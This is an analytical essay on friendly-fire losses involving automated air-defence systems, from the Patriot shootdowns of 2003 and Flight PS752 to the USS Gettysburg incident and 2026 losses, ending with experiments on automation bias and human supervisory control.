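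Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. It said the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. FlightGlobal also reports less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. However, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The British figure is safer because it comes from an inquiry into this engagement, while Hawley mentions his in passing. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, but they could hardly have asked anyone in ten seconds.

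American and British officials also explained the loss differently. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but it criticised those rules, the crew's training and the classification criteria. Patriot's computer treats a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, so the silent transponder contributed to the false label, but only because the criteria were broad enough to include a fighter coming in to land.

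### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before the system fired. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made the launchers ready. Hawley describes how this precaution failed ten days later.

Two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile. The battalion command post accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same real missile.

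The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so making the launchers ready removed the last barrier to firing. Two interceptors launched at once and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an F/A-18. Keeping the launchers from being ready had given a person control over firing, but the order that allowed them to fire sounded like an order to prepare.

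It is less clear where the false missile came from. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley's later account, radar interference produced a track with no object behind it, and the interceptor, which carries its own radar, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. If Central Command's summary is right, the error occurred at identification, and tighter criteria might have prevented it. If Hawley's account is right, the error occurred when the software created the track, and even perfect criteria would have been applied to an object that did not exist.

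Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals. If he was right, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because the same interference could have misled both. MIT Technology Review presents this as a hypothesis, and investigators had little evidence with which to test it. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody could compare the crews' memories with recordings, as Fogarty had done for the Vincennes.

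Riggs had travelled with the battalion before the invasion and saw false missiles appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the command post door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report he quotes, a battery in Jordan had encountered false tracks before the war, but the units in Kuwait never learned of this. The information could have made the crews more sceptical.

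One crew caught the error. Riggs's unnamed sources told him that a battery about 100 miles further south also displayed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed threat, took the time to examine the flight data, and held fire. The crew near Karbala could have called up the same data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone looked.

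Investigators disagreed about what the director should have done. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight, but Hawley considered this hindsight and thought the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. That defence may be too broad. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story from NBC News Clone, reports that Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. Central Command told The Washington Post that it would not discipline anyone.

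### Two losses in eleven engagements

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into this position. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and wanted to know how to keep them alert through long periods of boredom that might end in a minute of panic. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They reported that 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

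The figure is correct, but it rests on only 11 engagements, 2 of which hit friendly aircraft. If the engagements were independent and each had the same chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were not independent, because units changed their procedures after the first loss.

The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles within Patriot's reach and the crews had engaged them all, the same two losses would have made up about 2% of engagements. The losses amount to roughly one per 20,000 friendly flights. This rate is a better measure of the danger to a pilot, while the share of engagements better indicates how far a crew could trust a decision to fire. Neither can be used to forecast losses in another war precisely.

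The Defense Science Board preferred to reason from the number of opportunities for error. With about 60 fire units and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure might occur once or twice. Its first recommendation was therefore to repair Mode 4 IFF, which had also performed poorly in many exercises, and to add other protection such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

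### Whether training or programming was at fault

Hawley's explanation starts with decisions made long before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without establishing whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and the Army did not teach crews about it. After 1991, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow aircraft.

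An operator with this preparation has the authority to overrule the machine but no basis for doing so. When the screen shows a missile, the operator cannot tell a sound classification from a doubtful one, and agreeing seems safest. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that rest on conscious judgement, which excludes pressing the button because the machine recommends it.

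Later evidence partly supports this argument. When the Army tested Patriot's revised software in 2006, Hawley's team found that dropped tracks, lost connections and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common. The test crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Because the crews were poorly trained and the software still had faults, the test could not separate the effects of the two.

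The battery that held fire is harder to fit into the argument, because its officers came from the same army and presumably had similar training, yet they questioned the display once they had time. Riggs also reports that the next day the crew near Karbala saw 15 missiles on their screen and had lost contact with the command post, but did not shoot because they no longer trusted the system. One night's experience had changed their behaviour more than their training had. Their distrust would have been dangerous if any of the 15 missiles had been real, so crews still need to be able to tell real missiles from false ones.

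Hawley later became less confident that training could solve the problem. In 2017 he wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, since people are poor at watching for rare failures and stepping in within seconds. If that is right, an army could train its crews well and still have less human control than it assumes in its procedures.

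*Poor programming* (2011), a reader's letter in *Armed Forces Journal*, argues that incompetent programmers and managers, rather than automation, caused a Patriot failure that killed members of the Pennsylvania National Guard. According to the letter, the system tracked an incoming Scud correctly but did not display it because the missile did not match the programmed description, whereas a well-designed system would have shown the operators an unknown object.

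The example is unreliable. The writer was recalling an event in the 1991 war from memory, and the victims were killed by an enemy missile that Patriot missed. Congress's auditors found in 1992 that the battery at Dhahran had failed to track and intercept the Scud (the AI Incident Database reproduces the passage), so the central claim about correct tracking appears to be wrong.

The losses of 2003 better support the letter's main point. Somebody chose the broad criteria that the Tornado met, and operator training would not have narrowed them. Hawley largely agrees, since he traces the crews' failures to earlier decisions by developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. He differs from the letter's writer over the remedy. The writer trusts a well-programmed machine to ask a person before doing anything dangerous. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes a change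 of that kind, called Weapon Safe, which Hawley's team supported. It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, which avoids the ambiguity of an order to make launchers ready. But Hawley expects consent to be useful only if the operator can judge what the machine has proposed.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

The US Navy has also operated highly automated air defences for decades. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Navy's Aegis system with the Army's Patriot. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and they attribute the difference to doctrine, training and certification. Operators of comparable technology can therefore have very different jobs. A Patriot crew in 2003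 had learned to react quickly and trust the software, while an Aegis crew is supposed to use the software's output to inform its own judgement.

The Vincennes shows the risk in the Navy's approach. Kahn and colleagues count Aegis as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm, and the ship's recordings are consistent with that. Captain Rogers's adviser would have corrected the false reports that the aircraft was descending if he had relied on his console. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have waited if they had doubted theirs, so advice to trust the machine less would have helped them, but it could have hurt the crew of the Vincennes.

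Differences in doctrine do not explain everything, though. A Patriot control station holds two soldiers, while an Aegis cruiser has a room of specialists with separate displays and voice circuits. Patriot's main targets in 2003 were ballistic missiles, which leave a crew less time to act than an approaching airliner does. The battery that shot down the Tornado also had almost no contact with other units. The Navy's practices might not work for a Patriot crew of two with so little time.

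The Army copied part of the Navy's arrangement. The software tested in 2006 came with a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, which Hawley likens to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to give a fuller picture of the sky to the people who decide whether to fire. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the Army also added satellite radios to connect battalions with the headquarters that identify aircraft and authorise engagements. These changes address isolation, which better training alone could not have fixed, but they also add another stage that a report must pass through while a missile is on its way.

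### Flight PS752 and a display that pointed the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's main international airport on the morning of 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defence crews were expecting retaliation, but the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners. A Revolutionary Guard crew fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, and all 176 people on board died.

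In their final report of March 2021, Iran's accident investigators traced the misidentification to a misalignment of the unit's launcher. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning it with north, so every bearing on the display was wrong by about 105 degrees.

| | Actual direction | Direction on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Where the airliner was, seen from the unit | About 145 degrees (southeast) | 250 degrees (west-southwest) |
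| Where the airliner was heading | About 307 degrees (northwest) | 52 degrees (northeast) |

Rotating a display around its centre does not change distances, so the radar could still correctly measure how far away the airliner was and how quickly it was getting closer. But the rotation made the airliner, which had just left the airport, appear to be coming from open country and flying towards the capital.

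This kind of error is hard to notice from inside the unit because the readings all agree. Measuring the target again would have given the same wrong bearing. The crew needed a reference outside their own equipment, such as a landmark or another airliner whose true direction they knew. Headquarters could also have told them which flights were leaving, but the investigators found that the operator's report of the target never reached the coordination centre. He then fired without the permission that the procedure required.

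Many of the victims were Canadian citizens or residents, and a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government published its own analysis in June 2021. The team found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner and accepted that an operator had probably mistaken it for a hostile target. The two reports differ mainly over how much the operator's mistake explains. The Iranian investigators concentrated on the misaligned launcher and the operator's breach of procedure, and treated the error as something the authorities' precautions had not anticipated. The Canadian team held senior civil and military officials responsible for the conditions that allowed one operator's mistake to kill everyone on board, including the open airspace and weak command of the air defence units.

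The Canadian criticism applies whether or not the launcher was misaligned, because closing the airspace would have protected the flight from a rotated display, a nervous operator or a broken radio. The misalignment is harder for outsiders to confirm because Iran controlled the launcher, the crew and the military records. The airliner's flight recorders captured the effects of the attack on the aircraft but could not show what was on the operator's screen.

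### What a set of disasters can show

Bode and Watts examine PS752 alongside Iran Air Flight 655, the Patriot losses and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems, so habits formed around them could spread widely. Bode and Watts argue that the operator's reduced role has come to seem normal, although no government has openly decided that it is acceptable.

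Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems can support the claim that automation is widespread, and their cases show that it can leave an operator with very little real control. But they don't establish that this is usually so, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had destroyed the wrong aircraft. Inquiries seldom examine a crew that queries a doubtful track and holds fire. The battery that did not fire on the second F/A-18 is known mainly because another had just shot down the first.

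An analyst who compares only failures can also mistake a common condition for a cause. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 trusted their displays, but the crews who engaged nine Iraqi missiles presumably did too. Trust therefore cannot by itself explain why two of the 11 engagements went wrong. To learn whether trust made errors more likely, the analyst would need to know how often sceptical crews avoided a mistaken shot and how often they let a real missile through.

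Failures are much better evidence about mechanisms than about frequency. One case is enough to show that an order to ready launchers can cause them to fire, or that a descending fighter can meet the criteria for classification as a missile. Engineers can act on either finding without knowing how often it would recur. The cases also suggest where to look for the missing comparisons. Patriot batteries queried friendly aircraft throughout the 2003 war, and working data recorders would have preserved the false alarms that crews rejected as well as the two they believed.

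## The USS Gettysburg inquiry and the friendly-fire losses of 2026

Investigators can rarely compare a mistaken shot with one the same crew held back. The case of the US cruiser Gettysburg could have allowed such a comparison. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, its crew mistook two American F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. They destroyed the first, whose two aviators ejected just in time, and narrowly missed the second. They also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw a 152-page investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025 with heavy redactions. News coverage of the report explains in some detail why the jets looked hostile, but not why the crew did not fire on the third.

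### A plan that changed during the evening

Gettysburg commanded air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. It had this role because it was the senior Aegis ship in the region, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. Yet TWZ reports that the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shooting. Its officers did not help plan the air strikes the carrier launched that evening against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships.

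Marine Corps Times gives a timeline, apparently in Zulu time (GMT). The strikes began at about 5 p.m. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and some of the units involved never received it. Link 16 failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m.

The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. It probably made friendly aircraft harder to recognise by their behaviour, since a reassigned jet may not return by the route or at the time a ship's crew expects.

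At 11:25 p.m. the crew fired at a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. About a minute later they fired at a second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first.

### The faults by stage

TWZ and Marine Corps Times report most of the investigators' technical findings. The last column of the table below gives each fault's likely effect, which in several cases is an inference.

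| Stage | What went wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the ship | The crew reduced the coverage of the main radar, SPY-1, while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing | Less time to watch the jets before judging them |
| Detection from the air | An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft flying overhead, had trouble with its radar | A weaker second view of the same sky |
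| Track | IFF replies did not match the tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft | A correct reply might not reach the right track |
| Identification | IFF failed intermittently | The jets carried the label "unknown" instead of "friendly" |
| Shared picture | Link 16 dropped out repeatedly, and the ship had a problem with the position reports that aircraft broadcast over it | A second way of recognising the jets was unreliable |
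| Spoken reports | Some messages went unacknowledged as aircraft returned, and observers on the cruiser believed that all had landed | Any aircraft still near the carrier seemed likely to be hostile |
| Decision | The crew expected IFF and Link 16 to be working | The lack of a friendly signal looked like evidence of a missile |

Watchstanders told investigators about several IFF faults: old replies that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, replies that did not match the shared tracks, and tracks that spiralled. A missing Mode 5 reply can keep a crew from recognizing a friend, while an old reply left on the screen could make an enemy look friendly. An operator who knew only that the IFF was malfunctioning would therefore not have known which way to correct for it.

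The gaps in radar coverage probably mattered because they interrupted the crew's record of what the jets had been doing. The first jet had spent part of the evening refuelling other aircraft, and a radar track showing this could have distinguished it from a missile. If the crew lost sight of the jet during the helicopter landing, it may have reappeared on their screens as a new object heading towards the carrier. This explanation is plausible but not established, because published accounts do not include when the ship first tracked the jet.

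Some of the safeguards may also have failed together. According to Business Insider, which reviewed the report, investigators described "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, affecting identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. If the matching of IFF replies and the Link 16 position reports both relied on that system, its degradation removed two checks that the crew would have treated as separate. The helicopter landing and the Hawkeye's radar trouble look more like coincidences.

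### Where the warning stopped

The officers on watch most needed to hear that their IFF was unreliable, because this made a track's failure to answer IFF weaker evidence that it was an enemy. Others in the Navy already knew about the problem. CAPSS writes that the ship deployed with known problems in its IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability, and Business Insider reports that the Navy discovered the degraded system early in the deployment. Several watchstanders on board had also seen the IFF fail.

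TWZ reports that the crew did not properly pass information about the failures up the chain of command. Some of it must have got through, because Marine Corps Times describes a series of IFF breakdowns that the strike group left essentially unaddressed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its level of skill. Senior officers therefore seem to have treated these failures as part of the ships' general condition, and apparently were not led by them to tell crews to treat silent aircraft differently.

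The outgoing watch could also have passed on the warning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the malfunction. TWZ confirms that the team on duty was unaware of it but does not mention the change of shift. The warning was therefore not passed on at the handover to the people who had to judge these jets' tracks.

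Their ignorance is puzzling if the equipment failed as often as one account suggests. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, or about once every two hours. The article takes this figure from another account of the report and elsewhere labels Zulu times as local, so the number may not be exact. If it is even roughly right, almost anyone who had stood a few watches would have seen a failure.

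The operators may have known that the IFF often broke down but not realised that it was down at that moment. Intermittent faults encourage this mistake because the equipment recovers before anyone repairs it, so people get used to waiting. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which fits a crew that had seen both systems recover before. Link 16 had returned at least two hours before the shooting.

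A better handover would have solved only part of this problem, because even an accurate briefing at the start of a watch soon goes out of date if the equipment fails every two hours. It would help more if the display showed, beside each "unknown", whether the IFF had been working when the ship queried that aircraft.

### The chances to stop

The crew and the rest of the strike group had several recovery points, two of them before the first launch:

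1. The jets were coming in to land on the carrier, so people there must have known that some aircraft were still in the air. A question to the carrier could have corrected the cruiser's belief that all of them had landed.
2. "Multiple data points" should have shown the operators that the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times. The newspaper does not list them. Speed may have been one, because a fighter slows down to land and a cruise missile does not.
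3. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer saw "blue tracks", the colour for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had identified as an anti-ship missile.
4. A call came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us."
5. The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the strike group's watch, could have ordered the cruiser to cease fire, but gave no such order for almost five minutes.
6. The admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, investigators found, as reported in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

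The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode and then watched another leave the cruiser. To prevent that launch, an order had to come within about a minute of the first launch, a much shorter time than the five minutes of silence. After that, a cease-fire could still have protected the third jet and any others in the air, and might have called off the missile in flight.

The second aircrew said they turned on their afterburners, saw the second missile's motor burn out, and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. It then hit the sea. Their account suggests that they survived because the missile missed, and that nobody on the ships had corrected the error in time. The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact, which could instead mean that somebody called it off.

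The blue tracks are the most revealing item on the list because they show that a display somewhere in the strike group identified the contact as friendly while the cruiser's crew were treating it as a missile. On the submarine Greeneville, the correct range was likewise on a screen that the captain was not looking at. In the strike group, the person who noticed the blue tracks was a lawyer, whose job did not include identifying aircraft. It is unclear when the tracks turned blue. If it was before the first launch, someone could have saved both jets from attack, but if it was afterwards, the tracks could have helped only the second.

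TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A crew that hears such a call and carries on needs clearer authority or better discipline, but if the call never reaches them, they need a circuit that carries it into the combat information centre. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a suspected friendly-fire incident, but commanders saw what was happening too late for it to save the first jet.

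Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This is well supported for the group as a whole, but it does not follow that any one person had enough information. People on the carrier knew jets were landing, a lawyer saw friendly symbols, earlier operators knew the IFF was failing, and the cruiser's new watch had a track labelled "unknown". Each would have had to realise that somebody else lacked what they knew. The group had had little practice at this. Gettysburg and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one strike group official wanted a joint exercise longer than two days.

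### A fault in more than one ship

The investigators counted the problem with position reports among the ship's deficiencies, along with its IFF. Before the investigation came out, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval history site Station HYPO, had placed the fault in the aircraft, citing reports that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16. If so, the ship could not have received the jet's position over the link, however well its own equipment worked.

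When the Navy released the report, a surface warfare officer told reporters that the problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". The officer described it as a software problem that the Navy and its contractors were working to fix.

A software defect on many ships enters much earlier than a maintenance fault, when engineers write and test the code and the Navy accepts it. Any crew might then have faced the same false "unknown". If only Gettysburg had the fault, investigators might trace it to neglected maintenance, and a better-maintained ship would have shown two friendly jets. Most of the failures on Gettysburg that night were failures to recover from an error already in the system, and replacing the captain would not have removed it. Old equipment is not an obvious explanation either, since the American Homefront Project (2025), a public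 radio project, reported that the ship had the latest version of Aegis.

The software cannot be the whole explanation. More than 30 Navy warships took part in the fighting, and Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down an American fighter. Perhaps other crews coped better with the fault, or never faced returning jets, a recent missile attack and a helicopter landing at the same time. To find out, the Navy would have to count how often other ships labelled friendly aircraft "unknown" and held fire.

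Such a count could easily miss cases where luck prevented a loss. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy's public statements give different impressions of where the error lay. The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command emphasises training and teamwork and does not mention software. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised people up and down the chain for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair if the crew had reason to doubt the equipment, but nobody had told the watch on duty about the IFF, which was the best reason to doubt it. The investigators put most of the blame on the captain.

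### Repairs and retraining

The Navy responded to both the software fault and the crew's failure to catch it. In December 2025, officials said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting deficiencies in Aegis and was still working on them. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which oversees combat training for surface ships, had introduced 15 initiatives. Breaking Defense also mentions a new Office of Warfighting Advantage, which is meant to incorporate lessons from accidents into training. Hakimzadeh advised sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

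These figures measure effort and do not show how much safer a returning pilot is. It would be more useful to know what share of friendly replies ships lose in exercises before and after the software repairs, and in what share of handovers the new watch learns which systems are down. A senior official told reporters that the Navy could not say "with full confidence" that it had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

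### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Nobody doubted that Gettysburg had fired the missiles, but the account of who shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 changed within a day. The fighters went down at about 7 a.m. on the third day of the American war against Iran, and all six aviators survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

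On 3 March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported a different account from people familiar with the case. They suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and no longer favoured a missile from the ground. Central Command declined to comment during the investigation. Its first statement could still be correct, because "air defences" can include fighters, although the phrase more readily suggests a missile battery.

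Which equipment and people an investigator would examine depends on which version is true. If a battery fired, the investigator would ask how its software had classified the tracks, whether it was in automatic mode and what headquarters had told its crew, as after the Patriot losses of 2003. If a fighter fired, the investigator would ask about the pilot's own radar and IFF, any instructions from a ground controller, and what the pilot could see.

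A fighter pilot can also check a target by eye before firing, which a battery crew usually cannot. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that a pilot who receives no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft visually, and thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. If one Kuwaiti pilot fired at all three jets, that pilot may also have had time to look again between shots. But the forces defending Kuwait had reason to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had confronted hostile aerial targets around dawn.

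The public evidence that a fighter fired the shots is suggestive. Footage appears to show one of the F-15Es falling without its two tail fins. The former pilot inferred from the survival of all six aviators that the shots came from behind, probably from heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. Both fighters and soldiers with shoulder-fired launchers use such missiles, so the damage alone does not show who fired. The magazine's anonymous sources may have had better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

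It was also unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If they did not, the error may have begun in the American cockpits or in mission planning. The Kuwaiti pilot, like the Gettysburg's crew, would then have failed to recover from it, since a missing reply does not by itself justify an attack.

Later accounts confirm that this was friendly fire but don't establish how it happened. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still relied on unnamed sources for the Kuwaiti role. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service listed all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, but the involvement of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 remains a reported suspicion.

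### The F-16 lost in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command's statement of 6 December was the American military's first public explanation. The command's preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It added that Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces in the area, and that a full investigation was under way.

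Even the last event in the sequence is uncertain. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) says it is unclear whether anything hit the jet, while Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) describes it as shot down. Central Command's wording fits both accounts. A crew can eject before a missile reaches them, as the first Gettysburg crew did, and a pilot could also lose control while trying to escape.

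Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict, the three F-15Es and this F-16. By early December 2026, the accounts of these losses and of the Gettysburg shooting were at different stages.

| Loss | First official account | What changed | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18F, December 2024 | Gettysburg shot down one jet | The crew had fired at two jets and targeted a third; the IFF fault affected many ships | Investigation finished, published with redactions |
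| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Kuwaiti air defences shot them down | Unnamed sources suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Friendly fire listed in congressional data; the shooter and cause not officially explained |
| F-16, December 2026 | Another US aircraft targeted it incorrectly | Nothing yet | Preliminary assessment, full investigation under way |

On the day of the F-16 statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed* (2026) quotes his explanation that there is nothing friendly about it. He has a point, but the old term had the advantage of describing only an outcome, in which a force attacks its own side. The new term names one stage, targeting, and so suggests where the error occurred before investigators have examined the case. The Gettysburg's crew did target the wrong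 aircraft, but software had failed to show it as friendly, and nobody had warned them that this could happen. If the F-16's transponder had stopped working, or a data link had dropped its position, "incorrect targeting" would accurately describe the last step but mislead readers about the cause.

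## Experiments on people who rely on automated cues

Investigators can't rerun the night on the Gettysburg with working IFF to see whether the crew would have held fire, but experimenters can do something close to it. They write the scenario, so they know what each aircraft really is, and they can give one person a correct label and another a false one. This lets them separate mistakes that look alike from outside. On the Vincennes, for example, the military transponder code was a bad cue because it did not come from the airliner, while the altitude was a good cue that somebody misread or misreported. An IFF unit that followed the selected aircraft might have prevented the false code, but it would not have prevented the altitude error.

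### The Navy's simulator tests after the Vincennes

The research that Congress authorised after the Vincennes shooting became the Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace it to the attack on the Stark as well. (Susan Hutchins of the Naval Postgraduate School, not Edwin Hutchins, wrote this paper with Morrison and Kelly.) The Stark's crew had failed to fire at an attacker and the Vincennes's crew had fired at an airliner, so in signal detection terms the Navy needed better sensitivity, not a different threshold.

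The researchers deliberately made their scenarios ambiguous. Susan Hutchins and colleagues write that an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge a contact, and that two or three are seldom enough. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many aircraft fly between those altitudes.

Before testing a new display, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues watched experienced teams use the existing ones. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) reports that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's earlier behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario despite new information. These tests cannot show which of these mistakes the Vincennes crew made, but they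 make it less surprising that trained people reported a descent that never happened.

The programme responded with a prototype that rearranged data the ship already had. One panel plotted a track's altitude against its range and replayed the track's history, so officers no longer had to remember earlier readings. Another panel, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat. It also listed what was unknown and what an officer would have to assume to accept the assessment, such as that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. An officer who saw that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to check.

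Eight expert Navy teams tested an early prototype in a simulated combat information centre in San Diego. The researchers focused on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype beside the usual displays and two without it. At set moments the researchers asked which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious without it. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged less basic sensor data by voice.

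These results support the display as a whole but reveal little about the list of evidence. Morrison and colleagues could not test the panels separately, and the officers spent most of their time on other panels. The officers rated the list highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the reported measurements did not include mistaken shots. A display that prompts an earlier defence could also prompt an earlier attack on an airliner. The experiment also did not separate bad cues from bad readings of them, because it varied how the data appeared but not whether they were correct.

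### Missed events and false instructions

The founding experiments on automation bias used false cues. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied two errors that people make with automated aids: errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's advice when it is wrong.

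In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

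| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 59% | 97% |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 35% | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

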